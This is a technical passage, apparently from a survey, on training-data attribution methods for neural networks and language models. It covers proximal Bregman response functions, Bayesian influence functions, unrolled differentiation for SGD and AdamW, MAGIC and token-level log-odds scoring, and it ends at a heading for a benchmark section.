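To handle training that stopped early, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that the current parameters $\theta_s$ minimize. Write $f_i(\theta)$ for the model's outputs on example $i$ and $L_i$ for the loss as a function of those outputs. The PBRF gives the parameters

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta_s)\big)+\epsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2,$$

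$$D_i(y,y_s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y_s)-\nabla L_i(y_s)^\top(y-y_s).$$

Deleting $z_m$ again corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the loss at $y$ lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the current outputs $y_s$. It is zero at $y_s$, and it can't be negative because the loss is convex in the outputs. For squared error it is $\frac12(y-y_s)^2$, so the model's current prediction replaces the training label. For cross-entropy, it measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from their current values.

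The PBRF measures how the model would change if we reduced the weight of one example while keeping the model's predictions and parameters close to their current values. At $\theta_s$, the Hessian of the first term is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix, because the gradient of $D_i$ is zero there. Differentiating the PBRF then gives $g_q^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m$, the usual damped score. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also treats this score as the exact influence for a different question, rather than an approximate answer to the original one. Grosse and colleagues adopted this interpretation for their large language models.

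The four-point model from the first section shows how much the choice of question matters. Its points are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the best fit is 3. Suppose training started at 0, took tiny steps, and stopped at 2.

| What is compared | Fit with the 6 | Fit without the 6 | Effect of removing the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stopped model and a model trained further, to convergence, without the 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
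| Two models trained to convergence | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| The original run and a run of the same length without the 6 | 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| The PBRF without damping | 2 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| The influence estimate | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Comparing the stopped model with one trained to convergence without the 6 training examples makes them look irrelevant, because the longer training raises the fit by exactly as much as removing them lowers it. Bae and colleagues reasonably call this effect of extra training a nuisance, and argue that influence functions may be more useful than retraining when the effect is large.

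But someone auditing a model can avoid that problem by repeating the original run for the same number of steps. In this example, the influence estimate is 50% larger than the effect measured that way. Stopping early inflates the estimate by a larger factor in directions of low curvature, because the model learns more slowly there. The error can therefore change the ranking of training examples, whereas a uniform 50% overestimate would not.

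### What Bae and colleagues measured

Bae and colleagues applied the decomposition to logistic regression, several image networks, regression networks and a two-layer transformer language model. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, retraining from the same initial parameters each time. They then solved the intermediate problems by starting from the trained model and training for half the original number of epochs. They measured each part of the discrepancy by how much the model's outputs on the training set changed.

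All five parts were small for logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were larger than the linearization and solver errors. In the transformer, trained for ten epochs with the Adam optimizer, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

We can't read the five distances as shares of the total change. Changes in opposite directions can cancel, so the distances add up only to an upper bound. Continuing from the trained model (the warm start) also adds training that a repeat of the original run wouldn't include, so some of the non-convergence gap may just undo a change that the warm start introduced.

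Bae and colleagues also compared influence estimates for handwritten-digit classifiers with the actual changes in test loss. The table gives the correlations for five networks.

| Influence estimates compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Retraining from the start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
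| Continuing from the trained model, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Continuing from the trained model, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The scores correlate far better with the PBRF than with retraining. But LeNet's Spearman correlation is 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects account for much of its high Pearson correlation. This matters for users who read a ranking, because they rely on the order, which Spearman correlation measures.

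The near-zero correlations with retraining are weaker evidence than they look, because a correlation from 20 deletions has a standard error of about 0.23. Each deletion also had only one retraining run, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect might have correlated poorly with the measured effects. The PBRF comparison avoids most of this noise because it starts from the trained model and stays close to it.

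In a multilayer perceptron, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Wider networks had less linearization error, while depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap.

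A close match between the influence scores and the PBRF shows that the computation works, but not that deleting the top-ranked examples and fine-tuning again would change the model's answer. To check a LoRA model, one could solve the PBRF problem for each of a few dozen training examples, including known sources of a behavior and the examples with the highest scores. If the scores disagree with the PBRF, the linearization or the approximation of the inverse is at fault. If they agree but the PBRF also ranks the known sources low, calculating the same score more accurately won't help.

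### Replacing the inverse Hessian with sampled losses

*Bayesian influence functions* estimate influence without inverting anything. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider many versions of the model near the trained one, drawn from the distribution

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2\right).$$

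With the sign convention used here, the score is the covariance between the training example's loss and the query's loss across these versions. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training on the example should help with the query.

Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by repeatedly taking a small gradient step on a random batch, adding random noise, and pulling the parameters back toward $\theta_s$. They record the losses along the way. Near a well-behaved minimum, the leading term of the covariance of these losses is the damped influence score, with $\gamma$ as the damping. The remaining terms capture how the losses curve. The method doesn't invert the Hessian, so it still works when the loss has flat directions, and it can be used on a model that hasn't converged.

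The extra terms don't necessarily improve a ranking. In the four-point model, fully trained and with $\gamma=0$, the ordinary influence scores for a query at 3 are all zero, and the Bayesian scores are all $1/32$. The Bayesian scores correctly suggest that removing the 6 would raise the query's loss, but they rank the 6 no higher than the 3, whose removal would change nothing.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining a ResNet-9 image classifier on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The method's LDS was similar to EK-FAC's, slightly higher with small datasets and slightly lower with large ones. Both methods did consistently better than TRAK and gradient similarity, but the scores varied a lot across five repetitions of the whole experiment.

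They also fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text for one epoch. After retraining 100 models on random halves of the data, they reported an LDS of 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity, and 0.110 for the Bayesian score. The Bayesian result was the best from a wide search over sampling settings, so it probably overstates what a user with new data would get. They calculated the LDS by ranking the queries within each retrained model, while the standard LDS ranks the retrained models for each query, so these values may not be comparable with the 0.46 for EK-FAC on GPT-2.

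Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor result to sampling difficulties and expect better samplers to close the gap. That is plausible, since the result depended strongly on the sampling settings. Still, replacing the inverse Hessian with sampling gave a worse result than leaving it out, so the experiment does not support the idea that a non-invertible Hessian is what limits attribution in fine-tuned models.

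The Bayesian method's speed relative to EK-FAC depends on the task. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier. In a separate test that scored 400 training sequences for 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models because it didn't need to fit a curvature matrix first. That test didn't include retraining to check accuracy.

### When influence changes during training

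The Bayesian score works at any checkpoint, so researchers can use it to follow an example's influence during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another.

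At first, the dog example helps the network learn about sparrows because both are animals, but later it hurts because the network has to separate mammals from birds. The influence peaks when the network starts to learn a new distinction. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses throughout training, so the pattern isn't an artifact of the sampling method. Ordinary damped influence scores also showed it.

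They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. The loss on the cat changed most when they removed the dog around epoch 6,000, close to when the dog's influence on the cat peaked. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier.

The pattern also appeared in Pythia language models. Lee and colleagues measured influence between tokens that complete a sequence seen earlier in the text, such as the second "B" in "A B ... A B". Influence between these tokens grew for about the first 30,000 training steps and then fell. Very early in training, training on opening brackets and similar delimiters improved prediction of the closing ones, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed.

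Lee and colleagues tested whether timing has a causal effect by multiplying a three-million-parameter transformer's loss on repeated-sequence tokens by four during different 500-step windows. They kept the initial parameters and data order fixed. Without the intervention, the attention heads that copy repeated sequences formed at around step 7,000. Increasing the weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. The same increase near the start of training delayed or prevented their formation.

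These experiments show that no single influence value can describe an example's role throughout training, but not how often this matters in fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues studied networks learning from scratch, and a pretrained model that spends three epochs on a few hundred examples may not go through comparable stages. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether following influence over time improves retrieval of known sources.

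### Li and colleagues' checkpoint experiment

To test whether convergence affects these methods in LoRA fine-tuning, Li and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and measured the accuracy of DataInf, the gradient dot product and RepSim at each one. RepSim's accuracy stayed high as the models converged, while the two gradient-based methods did poorly and their accuracy fluctuated. DataInf's accuracy closely tracked the dot product's.

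They suggest that gradients near convergence no longer point consistently toward a minimum, and that having several minima makes convergence hard to judge. The parameters also kept moving after the training and validation losses had levelled off. They may have been drifting along flat directions, which would barely change the training loss.

The scores didn't reliably improve as training approached convergence, as they should have if distance from a minimum were the main problem. The dot product's failures are even harder to explain by that distance, because its one-step justification doesn't assume the model is at a minimum, although incomplete training can still make it a poor substitute for retraining.

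The experiment doesn't isolate convergence, because later checkpoints also have different gradients and have memorized more of the training data. For a token with predicted probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's output score is $p-1$, so when $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the gradient becomes 100 times smaller. A well-memorized harmful example could therefore rank below a benign one that the model still predicts imperfectly, even if the harmful example's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's. RepSim doesn't use these gradients, so it wouldn't have this problem.

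The correct ranking may also change between checkpoints, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues used the same labels at every checkpoint, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether the influence changed or the score was wrong.

Some controls could separate these explanations:

1. Compute cosine similarity alongside the dot product at every checkpoint. If cosine similarity stays accurate while the dot product doesn't, changes in gradient length are probably to blame.
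2. Within a single checkpoint, compare the correctly labelled examples that the score finds with those it misses. If the missed ones have much lower training losses, memorization is a likely cause.
3. Continue fine-tuning with a small penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights until the average gradient, including the penalty's, is close to zero. Then recompute the scores, with the penalty's curvature in the Hessian. An improvement would point to incomplete training, provided that the first two controls rule out a change in memorization.
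4. Retrain on random subsets, and save every retrained model at the same steps as the original. This gives an LDS for each checkpoint without any further training runs, and shows whether the real effects changed along with the scores.

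## Following the training run and its optimizer

Influence functions and the last-checkpoint dot product use only the final parameters, so they don't account for the length of the run, the order of the batches or the optimizer. *Unrolling* computes influence by differentiating through the recorded training steps. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and in principle it can account for any optimizer used in training.

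### Carrying a change forward

Suppose stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses $B$ examples per step, and we leave example $z_m$ out of the batch at step $t$. The update then lacks the term $-\frac{\eta_t}{B}g_{m,t}$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $g_{m,t}$ is the example's gradient at that step. The parameters after the step therefore differ from those in the original run by $\delta=\frac{\eta_t}{B}g_{m,t}$.

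At the next step, this difference changes the batch gradient by about $H_{t+1}\delta$, where $H_{t+1}$ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. SGD subtracts $\eta_{t+1}$ times this change, so the difference becomes $(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\delta$. Every later step multiplies it by another factor of the same kind. After $T$ steps, the query's loss has changed by about

$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,g_q^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,g_{m,t}.$$

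Hara and colleagues published this estimate in 2019 under the name SGD-influence. A positive value again marks an example that helped.

The two-step run from the discussion of TSLOO used the loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$ and a step size of 0.5. Training on $y=2$ moved $\theta$ from 0 to 1, and training on $y=4$ then moved it to 2.5. If the first point is dropped, $\theta$ is still 0 after the first step, a difference of −1. The second step multiplies this difference by $1-0.5\times1=0.5$, so the final difference should be −0.5. Replaying the run without the first point confirms this, since $\theta$ ends at 2 instead of 2.5.

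HyDRA, a 2021 method, sets all the Hessians to zero, which removes the factors and leaves only a dot product. In tests on a small image classifier, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* found that approximating the Hessian accurately was important for good results.

### What a short fine-tune does

With random batches, each step includes a given example with probability $B/n$. If the curvature, the learning rate and the example's gradient all stay constant, its expected effect over $K$ steps is

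$$\frac1n\,g_q^\top\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta(I-\eta H)^k\right]g_m.$$

In a direction with curvature $h$, the sum in brackets is

$$r(h)=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 0.1 and 100 steps, $r$ is 0.95. Without curvature, each step would add 0.01, for a total of 1, which is the weight gradient similarity gives every direction. The inverse Hessian would give this direction a weight of 10.

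| Curvature | 100-step run | Gradient similarity | Inverse Hessian | Damped inverse, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

The training run matches the inverse Hessian where curvature is high and gradient similarity where curvature is low. At a curvature of 0.1, training would need about 3,000 steps to get within 5% of the inverse-Hessian value.

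Both of the usual scores can therefore rank examples in the wrong order. Suppose the query's gradient is 1 in each of two directions, which have curvatures 10 and 0.1. Three training examples have gradients of $(5,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0.3)$. In the 100-step run, their scores are 0.5, 0.95 and 0.29, so the second example matters most and the third matters least. Gradient similarity gives 5, 1 and 0.3, which ranks the first example first. The inverse Hessian gives 0.5, 10 and 3, which ranks it last. The damped inverse with $\lambda=1$ ranks all three correctly.

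That value of $\lambda$ is $1/(\eta K)$, so strong damping can represent a short run as well as provide numerical stability. The common rule of setting $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature doesn't account for how long training lasted, so it may suit one fine-tune but give flat directions far too much weight in another.

Constant curvature is a strong assumption because the curvature of the loss changes with the model's predictions during fine-tuning. As the model memorizes an example, that example's gradient also shrinks.

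### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, a method that relaxes this assumption by dividing the run into a few segments. Within each segment, SOURCE treats the average curvature, average gradient and learning rate as constant, and the random variation at different steps as independent. It estimates the averages from saved checkpoints, uses EK-FAC for the curvature, and replaces the sum above with the nearly identical $(1-e^{-\eta Kh})/h$.

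Each later segment then multiplies an effect from an early segment by $e^{-\eta Kh}$. If a later segment has 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it retains about 90% of an earlier effect in a direction with curvature 0.1, but only about 0.005% in a direction with curvature 10. SOURCE can therefore attribute a model's output to a first training stage even when a second stage used different data. Ordinary influence functions have to combine the two datasets and assume that the final parameters are optimal for both.

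Because the method averages over possible batch orders, it needs only a few checkpoints and doesn't require a record of the exact steps at which an example appeared. Its standard version computes curvature and training gradients at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions.

The evaluation covered regression, image classification, BERT models and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. When each method could use only one training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC influence functions, TracIn and RepSim. In the GPT-2 experiment, which used retraining to compare RepSim with a gradient-based score, RepSim did worse.

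Two further tests stopped training after three epochs on deliberately noisy data. In both, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although influence functions had done better on models trained close to convergence. These results are consistent with the table above. But the tests used small networks trained on concrete-strength measurements and pictures of clothing, so the size of SOURCE's advantage may differ in a language model after a short fine-tune.

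### Why AdamW breaks the SGD formula

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for every parameter. Deng and colleagues studied how much this matters as part of a broader analysis of unrolled scores. They divide the errors into three levels:

- *Config-level* errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, for instance because it assumes another optimizer, batch order or learning-rate schedule.
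- *Algorithm-level* errors arise from approximations in the attribution method, such as treating the effect of a removal as linear.
- *System-level* errors arise from rounding and from GPU operations that don't give exactly the same result each time.

A recorded training log takes care of the batches and the learning-rate schedule. The optimizer is harder to deal with. Write $G_t$ for the batch gradient. For each parameter, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square,

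$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)G_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)G_t^2,$$

and then makes the update

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_tw)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, $w$ sets the weight decay, and $c$ is a small constant.

The first average is *momentum*. With $\beta_1=0.9$, a gradient has a weight of 10% in the average at its own step, 9% at the next and 8.1% at the one after. Removing an example from a single batch therefore directly changes the parameter updates for many steps, while the SGD formula accounts for a direct change only at that batch's own step.

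The second average scales the update and makes it nonlinear. Suppose the first batch contains two examples whose gradients for some parameter are 3 and 1, so $G=2$. Ignoring weight decay and $c$, AdamW moves the parameter by $-\eta\cdot2/\sqrt4=-\eta$. Without the first example, the batch gradient is 0.5 and the move is $-\eta\cdot0.5/\sqrt{0.25}$, which is also $-\eta$. The SGD formula predicts a difference of $1.5\eta$ between the two moves. Under AdamW, the example affects only later steps, through the stored averages.

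Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, removes a training example from the batch gradient and tracks how the parameters and AdamW's two running averages change as a result. Here too, each training step multiplies these changes by a matrix. Tracking three quantities instead of one takes about three times the memory and computation. The method can't save space with an ordinary random projection, because that would mix parameters that AdamW scales separately. Instead, it keeps a random selection of individual parameters and averages the scores over several selections.

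### How much the right optimizer helps

Deng and colleagues compared both formulas with TSLOO, which measures the change in final loss after dropping an example from one step and replaying the rest. They measured the actual effects of 50 random training examples on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B and calculated rank correlations for 256 queries. They trained GPT-2 on blocks of Wikipedia text for three epochs, and Llama on 512 Alpaca instructions for one epoch.

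| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 256 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.321 | 0.672 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 0.0001 | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.393 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
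| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled most of these correlations. The advantage reversed on a small digit classifier trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, where SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. The gains therefore come from matching the influence formula to the run's optimizer, and AdamW-influence isn't a better formula in general.

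The Llama results have a lot of error even with the right optimizer, and the runs used very low learning rates. With 512 examples and a batch size of 8, training took 64 steps, but the schedule had 100 warm-up steps, so if the listed settings are complete, the learning rate never reached the values in the table. When Deng and colleagues later fine-tuned all of Llama's weights on another instruction dataset, they used a rate of 0.00004, nearly seven times the highest in this test. Agreement is likely to be worse at such rates unless something else about the run compensates.

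Optimizer mismatch could also explain some of the poor rankings in Li and colleagues' tests, because none of their three gradient-based scores accounts for the optimizer. But TSLOO measures how one step changes the loss, and nobody has shown that correcting for the optimizer helps a score find harmful examples or the right backdoor trigger.

### Why learning rate and remaining steps matter

The factor $I-\eta H$ uses the Hessian from the original run, but a removal changes the parameters, and the Hessian may differ at their new values. With one parameter and SGD, the linear formula omits a term of about $\frac12\eta\,\ell'''\delta^2$ at each step, where $\ell'''$ is the third derivative of the loss. Since $\delta$ is proportional to the learning rate, the ratio of the omitted term to $\delta$ is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate would therefore cut the relative error to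 about a quarter for the same number of steps, or to about half if the number of steps were doubled to compensate.

The GPT-2 results fit this pattern. Doubling the number of 256-token blocks increased the number of training steps from 48 to 96. AdamW-influence's correlation then fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at the higher learning rate, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lower one. On the digit classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, even at the highest learning rate in this comparison.

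They attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation. But their implementation also replaces each batch's Hessian with the average outer product of its training gradients, and on the language models it discards most of the parameters. Errors in the Hessian would also grow with the learning rate and the number of steps, because each step's factor multiplies the Hessian by the learning rate. The trends therefore can't show how much of the error comes from linearization, but calculating the exact derivative for the same runs would.

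Deng and colleagues also derive an *error proxy*, which estimates without retraining how large the error is for each example. Write $u_t$ for the estimated parameter change at step $t$, and $s_i$ for the square root of $\hat v_t$ at parameter $i$. The error that this step adds to parameter $i$ then has a size of roughly

$$\frac{\eta_t}{s_i}\left(\|u_t\|^2+\frac{(H_tu_t)_i^2}{s_i}\right).$$

The first term reflects changes in curvature, and the second comes from AdamW's dependence on squared gradients. Adding up these errors over the remaining steps requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

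On two digit classifiers, each trained at two learning rates, the proxy's rank correlation with the actual error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. This may partly reflect that examples with large effects have large errors, since both terms grow with the square of the estimated change. Comparing the proxy with the size of $u_t$ alone would show what the formula adds. The proxy also doesn't involve the query, so it can flag an example whose error lies in parameters that barely affect the answer.

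The same trade-off appears when researchers use the scores to choose training data. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate by its estimated effect on validation loss a set number of steps later. On digits, the best of four such horizons was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. When they kept half of each candidate batch for Llama with LoRA, the AdamW formula gave a perplexity of 1.764 and the SGD formula gave 1.810. When they kept 80%, the two were nearly equal, at 1.859 and 1.872.

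### Exact derivatives with MAGIC

As of 2024, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had about 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Storage was the obstacle, because the calculation runs backward through training and needs the parameters and optimizer state at every step. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided storing every state by using REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) had introduced REPLAY to optimize the choices developers make before training.

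MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the query's final loss would change if each weight changed slightly:

1. Start with the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training.
2. Load the optimizer state and batch from the last step, and calculate how the weight of each example in the batch affected the loss through that step.
3. Carry the gradient back through the update to the step before, including its dependence on the optimizer's running averages.
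4. Repeat until the first step, and add up each example's contributions.

This requires no approximate Hessian and no assumption about a minimum. The derivative is exact apart from rounding, but the predicted effect of deleting an example is not, because deletion is a large change to the example's weight. In the two-step run above, a query at 3 has a final loss of 0.125. MAGIC would predict that removing the 2 raises this loss by 0.25 and that removing the 4 raises it by 0.75. The actual increases are 0.375 and 1.875. The predictions rank the two examples correctly but are much too small, because each example is half of the data.

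Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions for much smaller removals. They trained Gemma-2B with LoRA on roughly 300,000 instruction examples, removed random 1% subsets, retrained, and compared predicted and actual losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, MAGIC's LDS was also close to 1 for small removals. Across their experiments, MAGIC's LDS fell as the share removed rose toward 20%, and the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, often scored below 0.4.

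Each query requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. Attributing 50 answers would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* points out that specialized software speeds up ordinary training but doesn't yet exist for these calculations.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by combining queries. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can attribute any weighted sum of the queries' losses, so attributing the average loss on 100 prompts takes only one pass. To recover scores for individual queries, they choose a limited number of combinations, run a pass for each, and project every query's scores onto the results. Their two methods did better than the alternatives on an image classifier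 and a 92-million-parameter language model.

MAGIC also has requirements that rule out many existing models. The training run must be deterministic, with the same batches, starting values and other random choices each time. It must also be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ordinary AdamW can violate this because it takes a square root, whose slope becomes infinite as its argument approaches zero. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore added a small constant inside the root for both language models. Someone whose model was trained without that change may have to train a new one, and the scores would then describe the new model.

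### What near-exact predictions show

MAGIC, TRAK and EK-FAC all predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up one score per example. MAGIC's success on Gemma shows that such a sum can be accurate for a LoRA model when the group is small. The large errors of TRAK and EK-FAC in the same test must therefore come largely from how they approximate the derivative, rather than mainly from assuming that effects add. Their approximations include using gradients from the final model, simplifying the curvature and ignoring the optimizer.

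The LDS of 0.97 also indicates that the method estimates the scores of individual examples accurately, not just the group totals. Chen and colleagues show that when effects add, the correlation across random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and exact scores of the individual examples.

However, the comparison favours MAGIC in one respect. MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular run, with every random choice fixed, while TRAK and EK-FAC estimate what training does on average. Even a perfect prediction of the average could miss effects specific to that run. In Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, such a prediction would have correlated at most 0.85 with the results of a single run. That limit was for random halves of the data, and it could be much lower when only 1% of the data changes. Some of the older methods' apparent error may therefore arise because they predict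 the average rather than a single run.

Ilyas and Engstrom also tested only random removals and the loss on fixed answers. Running MAGIC on Li and colleagues' Grammars dataset would connect their result to the retrieval failures. The dataset has 900 short examples, so fine-tuning takes little computation and a few dozen queries would be feasible. If MAGIC ranked examples of the query's transformation near the top while DataInf did not, DataInf's approximation would be the cause of its failure. If MAGIC also missed them, and retraining confirmed its predictions, the labels would not reliably indicate which examples influence the loss.

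### Longer runs and other seeds

Exact differentiation can fail over a long run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each backward step. Growth of 0.45% per step multiplies the derivative by about 1.6 over 100 steps but by about $10^{59}$ over the full 30,518, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the derivative removed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each LDS was estimated from only 12 subsets, so the true correlation could still be moderate.

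Short windows worked much better. In a model with 152 million parameters, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four windows of 100 steps, while the gradient dot product at a single checkpoint scored close to zero. On the smaller model, a 400-step window had an LDS of −0.08. The longer windows also had smaller batches, so the number of steps may not be the only reason they did worse. Fine-tuning may be more stable than training from scratch, since Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary steps were enough to make training smooth.

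Even the accurate rankings applied to only one training run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer and scored the same blocks of text again, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.09. Averaging exact scores over several seeds would give a ranking for the training procedure rather than a single run, but it would require a backward pass for each seed and query.

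Group-level patterns were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Their average score was close to zero, but when the researchers deleted all of them and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The scores accurately predicted the effects of small removals within 100 steps, but not the effect of removing a whole source over much longer training.

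*Small edits, large models* (2026) also found a stable group pattern when it applied MAGIC to a model trained on 236 documents, including some Wikipedia edits related to animal welfare. Across five training orders, those edits always filled the top ten places for questions about animal welfare. For general questions about the same subjects, they appeared in the top ten about as often as expected by chance. The edits share a topic with the welfare questions, so BM25 might have produced a similar list.

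## Which loss and which tokens the score uses

A training document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens. Many implementations average them, so a 240-token document that states a fact in five tokens gets a score that depends mostly on the other 235. Cross-entropy makes this worse because its gradient is small for tokens the model already predicts well, which after fine-tuning often include the tokens that state the fact. Yu and colleagues changed the loss and the way of combining tokens, without retraining the models they were studying, and raised recall from almost zero to 100% on some tasks.

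### How cross-entropy shrinks the gradients of learned tokens

Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The cross-entropy loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The *negative log-odds* is $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compares $p$ with the probability left for all other tokens. Their gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

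and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}.$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.5 times as long as the log-odds gradient at $p=0.5$ and 0.01 times as long at $p=0.99$. If two tokens have equally long log-odds gradients, cross-entropy therefore gives a half-learned token 50 times the weight of a well-learned one. Yu and colleagues show that the log-odds gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$, however confident the model is.

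When the query's answer is a single token, changing the query's loss multiplies every training document's score by the same number, so it does not change the ranking. Only changing the loss on the training documents can then improve it.

The factor $1-p$ belongs in the influence formula because training minimized cross-entropy, so a slight change in an example's weight moves the parameters in proportion to its cross-entropy gradient. But if someone removed every document that teaches a fact, the model would no longer predict the fact's tokens well, and gradients that are tiny now would be large. Log-odds gradients may therefore predict the effect of a large removal better, even though they predict the effect of a very small one less accurately.

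### Scoring one token at a time

In a linear layer, the weight gradient is a sum over token positions, so some scores split into one term per position. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, computes these terms for the gradient dot product, K-FAC and EK-FAC. A term doesn't measure the effect of deleting that position's token, as Grosse and colleagues pointed out, because the activations at each position also depend on the preceding text.

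Yu and colleagues use these terms to score each document by the mean of its $k$ highest-scoring tokens, usually with $k=10$. Suppose two documents have 100 tokens each. Document A has one token that states the answer, with a log-odds score of 40 and $p=0.99$, and its other tokens score zero. Document B is irrelevant, and each of its tokens has a log-odds score of 0.5 and $p=0.5$.

| How the document is scored | A | B | Ranked first |
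|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.004 | 0.25 | B |
| Cross-entropy, top 10 | 0.04 | 0.25 | B |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Log-odds, top 10 | 4 | 0.5 | A |

Neither change is enough here without the other.

### The CATT benchmark

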